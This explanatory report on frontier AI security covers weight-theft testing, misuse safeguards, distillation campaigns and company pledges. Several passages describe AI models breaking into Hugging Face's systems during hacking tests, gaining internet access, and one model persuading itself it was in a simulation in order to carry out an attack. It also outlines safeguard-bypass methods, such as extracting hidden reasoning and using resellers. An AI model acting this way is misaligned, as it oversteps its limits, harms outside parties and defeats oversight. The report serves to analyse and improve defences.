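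A successful attack is much more informative than a failed one. Suppose that Alder's developer commissions ten independent attacks and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. The tests therefore can't rule out a success rate of about one in four per attempt, which is a high risk against a state that can keep trying. The testers may also be forbidden to use bribery or burglary, which a state could use.

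**Embedded evaluators** are outside assessors who have nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), with six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

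| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | No power to delay announced | OpenAI can request one |

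Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

An embedded evaluator can notice what a self-report leaves out. Someone who works in the company every day might have asked why contractors were using a powerful model without filters, or seen that engineers routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but the examiners have more authority because a bank can't send them away and their agency can order it to fix a problem. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and if Anthropic ignores a warning, METR can do little except publish.

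It is also unclear how much these evaluators will learn about theft. All four organisations are known for studying models, not for breaking into networks. An assessor at OpenAI covers security only if the agreed scope includes it. At Anthropic, METR's staff could see many of the everyday controls that employees see, but observing those controls doesn't test whether an attacker could get round them. A company would still need skilled attackers, preferably including some from a government agency, to find out whether a state could steal its weights.

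### Publishing a weakness without helping a thief

Evaluators can usually publish a finding that a model is deceptive safely, but thieves can use a security finding. If a tester discovers an old backup of Alder's weights on a poorly protected server, publishing the finding immediately would tell thieves where to look. Once Alder has deleted the backup, the tester can describe the mistake so that other companies can learn from it.

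A short delay in publishing solves the problem when the company can fix the weakness quickly. But some weaknesses take years to fix, such as a flaw in a chip the company has already bought thousands of. Publishing the details would leave the weights exposed until the flaw was fixed, while saying nothing would give customers and governments a false idea of how safe the weights are.

Even an overall rating gives attackers some information. A criminal syndicate that learns a company is just below SL3 may decide an attack is worth trying. The best-resourced states learn less from the rating, because they can probe the company's defences themselves and may already know more than the reviewers. Keeping the rating secret would protect the company mainly from weaker attackers, and it would hide from the public that stronger ones could probably get in.

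Companies also have selfish reasons to withhold findings. OpenAI could use its right to remove "confidential" information to withhold a dangerous technical detail, but also an embarrassing fact about how many people can copy the weights. Anthropic's narrower right leaves less room for this, but outsiders who see only a blacked-out passage can't tell which kind of information was removed. The evaluator can tell, and could state publicly whether each redaction was necessary.

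Evaluators can also publish much about their tests without helping thieves. They could describe the kind of attacker they imitated, what access they started with, how far they got, how long the company took to notice, and whether it has fixed the problem. In the Mythos Preview case, outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's security from the several weeks that passed before it found out about the unauthorised use than from the 90 minutes it then took to respond, and neither figure would help anyone repeat it.

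## Safeguards on the use of deployed models

Even if a developer prevents the theft of its model's weights, customers can still misuse the model. The group that wants to start an epidemic could open an ordinary account, pose as a vaccine team and ask Alder for help. Deployment safeguards are meant to prevent this, and developers use several at once because each fails in different circumstances. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) sorts current practice into changes to the model, controls on the running service, and tests before release that help decide how strict those controls should be.

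### What a request passes through

The group needs an account before it can ask Alder anything. The developer can require a payment card or proof of identity, and refuse customers in countries it doesn't serve. These checks deter casual abusers and make it harder for banned users to return, but they do little against someone using another person's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a victim's API key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the account holder's identity would not have exposed the criminals, because the key belonged to a real business.

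If the group asks outright for help with a weapon, Alder will probably refuse. Developers teach refusal by training the model on examples and rewarding the responses that people, or other AI systems, prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this changes the model's surface behaviour without removing the ability. Further training on a few dozen harmful answers can sometimes undo the refusal training, so a developer that lets customers retrain its models also has to check the training data those customers use.

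Separate programs called classifiers filter requests and answers. A classifier can be a small model trained for this job, a large model with written instructions, or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Filtering answers as well as requests helps when a malicious group disguises a question, because a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information. Filters do worse when the group splits its project into many small questions that are each harmless on their own.

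Monitoring can catch this because it covers everything an account has done. Suppose the group asks 40 innocent-looking questions, each with a 10% chance of raising a weak warning, while an ordinary user's question has a 0.1% chance. If the developer investigates every account with at least two warnings, it will catch the group about 92% of the time. It will also investigate fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary users who ask that many questions. In practice, the group could spread its questions over several accounts, and a genuine vaccine team might raise as many warnings as the fake one. Monitoring also usually happens after the model has answered, so the group may already have learned something.

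Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude do some of this monitoring, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, a short instruction asks Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

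In tests, Claude's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. But the tests used another AI system as the benchmark, so they would not count misuse that both systems missed. Claude may also rate a conversation as safe because the user has convinced it that they work on vaccines.

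A developer can ban accounts it catches breaking its terms. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The total covers breaches of any of its terms, including the rule about where people may use Claude, so it is a poor measure of how many users were dangerous. Banned users keep whatever they have learned and can try another company's model.

Reporting a user to the authorities can achieve more than a developer can alone, because police can search a laboratory. Developers most routinely report child abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. In about five-sixths of these cases, software had matched a file to a library of known material. No similar library exists for plots to make a virus, so somebody has to judge what a conversation means.

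### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,990,000 |
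| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Only about 1 flag in 100 marks a harmful request. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or more than eight hours for every harmful request found. A service that receives a billion requests a day would need over 10,000 full-time reviewers. With so many false alarms, they could easily dismiss a harmful request as another one.

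Catching more harmful requests would barely help, since the filter already misses only one. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%, about 1 in 11 flagged requests would be harmful.

Developers can also pass flagged requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. If this second check kept 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 94 real cases and 100 false ones to read, which would take 16 hours. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If one wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question, the other will often flag it too.

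The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Automatically blocking one answer may be acceptable even if most of the users affected are innocent. Banning all of those users would be much harder to justify, and reporting them all to the police would be unreasonable.

The 1% false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues report would produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Self-assessment covers many kinds of misuse, most of them far more common than weapons plots, so a larger share of its flags will be correct. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 1 flag in 14 would be correct. People still could not read that many false alarms, so the priority score matters at least as much as the flag.

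### What Anthropic caught and what it missed

Anthropic's threat report, published in September 2026, covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, propaganda, biological misuse and one case of distillation of a top model. In one case, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's hacking tools, AI agents rebuilt them automatically. In another, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

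Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. But by the time it intervened, the Russian-speaking group had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and stopped these attempts. That is fair, but a company can only report the misuse it finds, and Anthropic's report contains only its most notable cases, so readers can't learn from it what share of attackers Anthropic catches.

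Apart from the distillation case, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful hacking. The safeguards may well have helped, but access to Mythos was also restricted, so most criminals never had a chance to test them.

Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed a more basic failure. In May 2025, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met its own standard. But from that month until April 2026, according to The Next Web, the company's biological-weapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant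 for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging used to send suspicious conversations for review.

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out someone seeking help with a weapon, and that one of them would probably have hired such a person. The group planning an epidemic could therefore have got past the filters by getting someone hired as a contractor.

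After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

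This is good evidence that nobody openly used the platforms to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence that nobody did so through careful questions, because Sonnet 5 flagged only about nine transcripts for every million exchanges and people read very few of the others. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

### Different abilities for different users

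Hacking ability is especially hard to restrict because defenders need it too. A program that finds a flaw in a hospital's network helps whoever uses it first, whether they want to repair the flaw or exploit it. Developers have responded with tiered access, which gives vetted users abilities that the public can't use.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trusted-access programme in February, and in April the company added tiers that give users more powerful capabilities if they pass stricter checks. Anthropic was more restrictive that spring. It gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

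By August, OpenAI had two access tiers for vetted users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, while Daybreak Red also allows offensive work. In tests reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced hacking requests, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%. The version for Daybreak Blue answered 2%, so joining the lower tier makes almost no difference for these requests.

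A developer can also stage a release, giving a strong model to a few users first and adding others as it learns how they use it. OpenAI did this with Astra's hacking abilities after finding that the model, with the right tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released Astra widely on 3 September 2026 but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

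Tiered access means the developer judges people as well as requests. Judging people is often easier, since a power company, for example, can prove its identity. But a stolen account is more dangerous when the model answers 95% of advanced hacking requests instead of 1.5%. A large organisation may also have thousands of employees, any of whom could misuse its access. Despite Mythos Preview's limited release, contractors have already used it outside their assigned work.

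Early access gives selected defenders a head start of only months, because freely downloadable models soon reach similar hacking ability. Defenders outside that group can't use the model directly, so a hospital in another country may have to wait for its suppliers to find the flaws in its software.

### When the user is the developer

A company's employees use its strongest models before anyone else, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover this internal use as well as public releases. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 support this argument.

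In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). A developer has a good reason to lower safeguards in such tests, because if a model refuses every hacking task, the developer learns little about what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. But when safeguards are lowered, the test environment has to contain the model.

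Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public service and said they would probably have prevented the breach. If OpenAI is right, its customers were using a better-protected system than its own researchers were.

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. Afterward, it required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored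 models.

By November, OpenAI was also training models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In September, the new monitoring detected that isolation had failed again and a research model had gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI acted on the warning, pausing training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

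Anthropic took longer to notice break-ins by its own models during hacking tests. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest break-in occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. One model recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

A minimum standard for deployment safeguards would therefore have to cover employees, contractors and models under test. Some internal work and testing can't be done with the public filters on, but the developer can still isolate the model, keep logs and have people watch what it does.

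### Costs to people doing nothing wrong

One objection to all these safeguards is that they can make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. The average rate of false alarms can hide how badly this affects some users. Suppose that virologists send 20,000 of the 10 million requests in the earlier example and receive 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. The filter would still wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless requests overall, but it would wrongly flag 40% of the virologists' requests.

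Developers accept that safeguards can block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. The main reply to this problem is that tiered access can give genuine researchers what the public filters block. This works well for a large institute whose staff can prove who they are, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory unknown to American companies may find it much harder to qualify.

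The developers also reply that some checking is unavoidable because harmful and beneficial biology look alike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce biological and nuclear dangers, argues that research with both harmful and beneficial uses should continue, with safeguards and monitoring. This justifies some delay for a scientist working with dangerous viruses, but not a filter that blocks every question about vaccines. A developer could show how well it makes this distinction by publishing how often its filters block verified biologists.

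Monitoring also threatens privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, their legal troubles and their employers' secrets. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) promise privacy safeguards and clear review processes. Automated checks help because reviewers need to read only the small share of conversations that software flags. But the software still examines the rest, and a government could demand any records the company keeps.

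Deleting conversations quickly would protect users better but would make past failures harder to investigate. Anthropic could check what its contractors had done during the eleven months without filters only because it still had the transcripts.

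## Copying by distillation and open release

Securing Alder's weights doesn't prevent other models from gaining the same abilities. A rival developer can train its own model on a large supply of Alder's ordinary answers without ever touching the weights. The safeguards on Alder's public service are designed to detect customers who want help with a weapon, rather than rivals collecting ordinary answers. Limits on outgoing data can't keep those answers in, because they are what Alder's developer sells. Another company might also reach Alder's level independently and publish its model.

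### How one model learns from another

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller and cheaper. Google researchers developed it in 2015 for images and speech, and developers now commonly use it to create artificial training data, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate.

Engineers call the strong model the "teacher" and the model they are training the "student". They collect questions, ask the teacher to answer them and save its answers. They discard the wrong or badly written ones, often using another model to identify them. Then they train the student on the rest, adjusting its weights until it gives similar answers to the same questions. They test the student and collect more of the teacher's answers in subjects where the student is weak.

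*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used a second OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. A developer pays for each answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

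The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the working for a maths problem shows the student how to solve similar problems, while the final answer may be a single number. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and much of the effort in recent campaigns has gone into extracting it. A teacher can also mark the student's own attempts instead of supplying answers. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Just Security.

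### What reaches the copy

The student's developer doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it still needs a starting model and the chips and engineers to train it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as transferring ability "with minimal performance loss", whereas AsiaOne reports that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Both can be true, because a student can come close to its teacher on the tasks it was trained for and remain well behind on others.

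Even if Alder's developer blocks dangerous answers about viruses so that rivals can't collect them, a rival's copy might still help with dangerous virology. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about either. The student model was probably already trained on plenty of biology, and better general reasoning lets it use that material. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Anthropic gave no measurements with this finding, and it would benefit commercially if governments treated distillation as a danger. But the group planning an epidemic might get useful help from a copy whose developer never asked Alder about viruses.

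Alder's filters, monitoring and account bans would not apply to the copy. Refusals could carry over, since a student model trained on them would learn to refuse, but a developer collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. The White House warned in April 2026 that copiers can also deliberately remove protections, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. A responsible copier could add its own safeguards, but Alder's developer would have no say in them.

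The developer would also have no say in what the copy is used for. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's September threat report describes much larger campaigns. The last column of the table converts each total to an average rate over the period.

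| Developer, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but over a much shorter period, and its daily rate was more than half as high.

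Operators affiliated with Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says the results helped train three versions of Qwen. In June it had accused Alibaba of a smaller campaign of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Unless Anthropic later traced more of the early traffic to Alibaba, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, so detection had evidently not stopped the campaign.

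Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu, but the data had gone to Anthropic, an American company.

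On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a different kind of campaign, which it had stopped two months earlier. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models without breaking the encryption that protected it. The operators copied an encrypted record of the reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another, and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. It linked a core group to people working for Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no evidence for that link.

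On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew about this. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

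The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details, though separate accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI also support its central accusation.

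### Standard practice or theft

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne. The Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

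The Chinese officials are right that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic itself says so, and Toner notes that academics widely distil commercial models without objection, provided they aren't building a competitor. But a general defence of distillation doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which is that others used its models without permission, on a huge scale, through false identities and stolen payment cards.

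Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models, so a company that does this without permission may be in breach of contract. The terms are hard to enforce against a customer in another country who signed up under a false name. Using stolen cards or access keys is a crime whatever the purpose. US officials also warned in Chengdu that collecting model output might in some cases count as theft of intellectual property. American export controls don't help much, because they were written for things like chips and software that leave the country. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model".

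People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation improved the companies' models. The advisory bases its claim that distillation is important on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these only show how much the companies wanted the data. For example, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Chinese developers also have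 an unusual need for the data because they are short of advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could easily do.

### Why blocking it is hard

The agencies recommend that American companies look for abnormal use, share what they find, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers.

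Checking accounts for heavy use would catch only some of the campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock. That rate is high for a person but not for a program writing software. The users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four suspicious prompts each over two days. No limit on individual accounts would have caught them, and OpenAI had to recognise the same pattern across thousands of accounts.

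Banning accounts achieves little on its own. According to Just Security, when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to disguise its activity. Many of the accounts belong to resellers known as transfer stations, which sell access to people in countries the developers don't serve. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had bought such transcripts, so it could train on Claude's answers without asking Claude the questions itself.

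Companies can make their models' answers less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1, new accounts using the programming interface can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing more. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents similar measures as a matter of safety. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

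This is a very large improvement, but an attacker needs only one method that works. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. If 0.2% of 12,000 tricks worked, the attacker would have 24 to choose from. Blocking would also have to be nearly complete. If Anthropic had stopped 99% of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, 1.5 million would still have got through, about 300 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers used.

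If the company mistakenly gives an honest customer subtly worse answers, the customer may never find out, whereas they could complain about a ban. Worse answers could be dangerous in a field such as medicine or engineering.

Distillers also target models with weaker safeguards. Z.ai tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic says that Z.ai's staff chose these because they judged the safeguards weaker. This is good evidence that safeguards work, and that one company's safeguards can shift the attacks to another. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about such attacks.

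OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has argued that technology can solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless pressed the government to act, and officials have threatened sanctions. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers much. The surest protection is not to offer a model to the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are available only to selected users.

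### When the developer gives the weights away

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to distill or steal the model to copy it. The company can later publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it or delete the old one. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests. If a tester discovered a year later that the model could help make a virus, the developer could do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

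Most people use open-weight models for much more ordinary reasons. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, attributes the models' spread to lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and adds that many organisations neglect the risks. Researchers can examine and alter the model, which no closed service lets them do freely. A business that runs its own copy also doesn't depend on a few suppliers, any of which could raise its prices or withdraw a model. Outside the United States, the risk that a supplier will stop serving the country also matters a good deal.

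Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Some American politicians are less comfortable with Chinese models. In June 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill to keep AI from China and other rival states out of federal agencies.

Hidden behaviour is a reasonable worry for a government, since a buyer can't easily tell whether a model contains a backdoor. But banning agencies from using Chinese models would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals could still download them. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would also be equally easy to misuse.

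A hacker also needs software that lets a model carry out a break-in step by step. Anthropic reports that frameworks anyone can download, such as PentAGI, now supply much of it. Other criminals use closed models through the same kind of reseller that distillers use. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 deceptive dating apps got access to Claude through a reseller, and over two weeks its 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Blocking resellers therefore hinders both distillers and ordinary criminals.

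### What a lead of months is worth

If an open-weight model will match Alder within months, Alder's developer might question spending billions to guard its weights. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind the frontier.

Such estimates generally count from a model's release, but a thief can steal the model before then. If Alder finishes training in January, goes on sale in April and is matched by a free model in October, someone who steals it in January gets a nine-month lead, while someone who steals it in September gets one month. Security therefore matters most before release, when there are also no public answers from which to distil the model.

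Whether those months matter depends on the kind of harm. In hacking, they give defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. As long as the lag lasts, each new closed model gives defenders another few months with better tools than most attackers have. But defenders have to use the time, and an extra six months may not help a hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates.

With biological weapons, the advantage can't be renewed once a freely available model is good enough to guide the group through making its virus, because a better model at Alder's developer doesn't make the free one less dangerous. In the months before that point, DNA suppliers could still tighten their screening and health agencies could improve their outbreak surveillance. But new vaccines and factories usually take longer than that, so a delay helps most if people have already planned how to use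 it.

If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason for the narrow gap, defences like OpenAI's should widen it, and each month of secrecy would protect a bigger advantage. A rival that could no longer copy Alder through its answers would also have more reason to steal the weights. If the gap stays at about six months, cheaper measures such as cutting the number of staff who can copy the weights would still be easy to justify, but spending tens of billions on SL5 to delay an ordinary commercial model's spread by half a year would be much harder to defend. The case for SL5 is stronger when the developer keeps a model to itself and uses it to speed up its own research, since a thief could use that model to build the next model.

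## Promises made to governments and whether they were kept

A developer can change its own safety framework at any time, but going back on a promise to a government is more awkward, especially if competitors made the same promise on the same day. The leading developers have made several such promises since 2023. None is legally binding, and the wording is often so loose that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

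### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, keep them in a suitably secure environment, and limit access to people whose jobs required it. They also agreed to run a programme for detecting insider threats, to the same standard they applied to their most valuable trade secrets.

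That last benchmark is weaker than it sounds, because a company decides how well to guard a trade secret based on what losing it would cost the company. If someone stole Alder and used it to start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on other people. Alder's developer could therefore keep this promise fully and still protect Alder far too little. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing them.

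The White House also changed which models the promise covered (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The July version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The September version could therefore cover a new model from a company well behind the leaders, even if the July version would not.

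In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. This group was more international, and included Mistral from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax. The signatories repeated the 2023 promise to invest in protecting unreleased weights. They also made a new promise that each would publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

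Most Chinese developers made their promises within China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data, secure the hardware and software their models run on, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier risks. The promise to secure hardware and software partly overlaps with the American promise on weights. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the companies didn't have to publish thresholds at which they would hold a model back.

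### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (called SpaceX or SpaceXAI in later reports). The accord uses "super intelligence" simply to mean AI, because Trump prefers the term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

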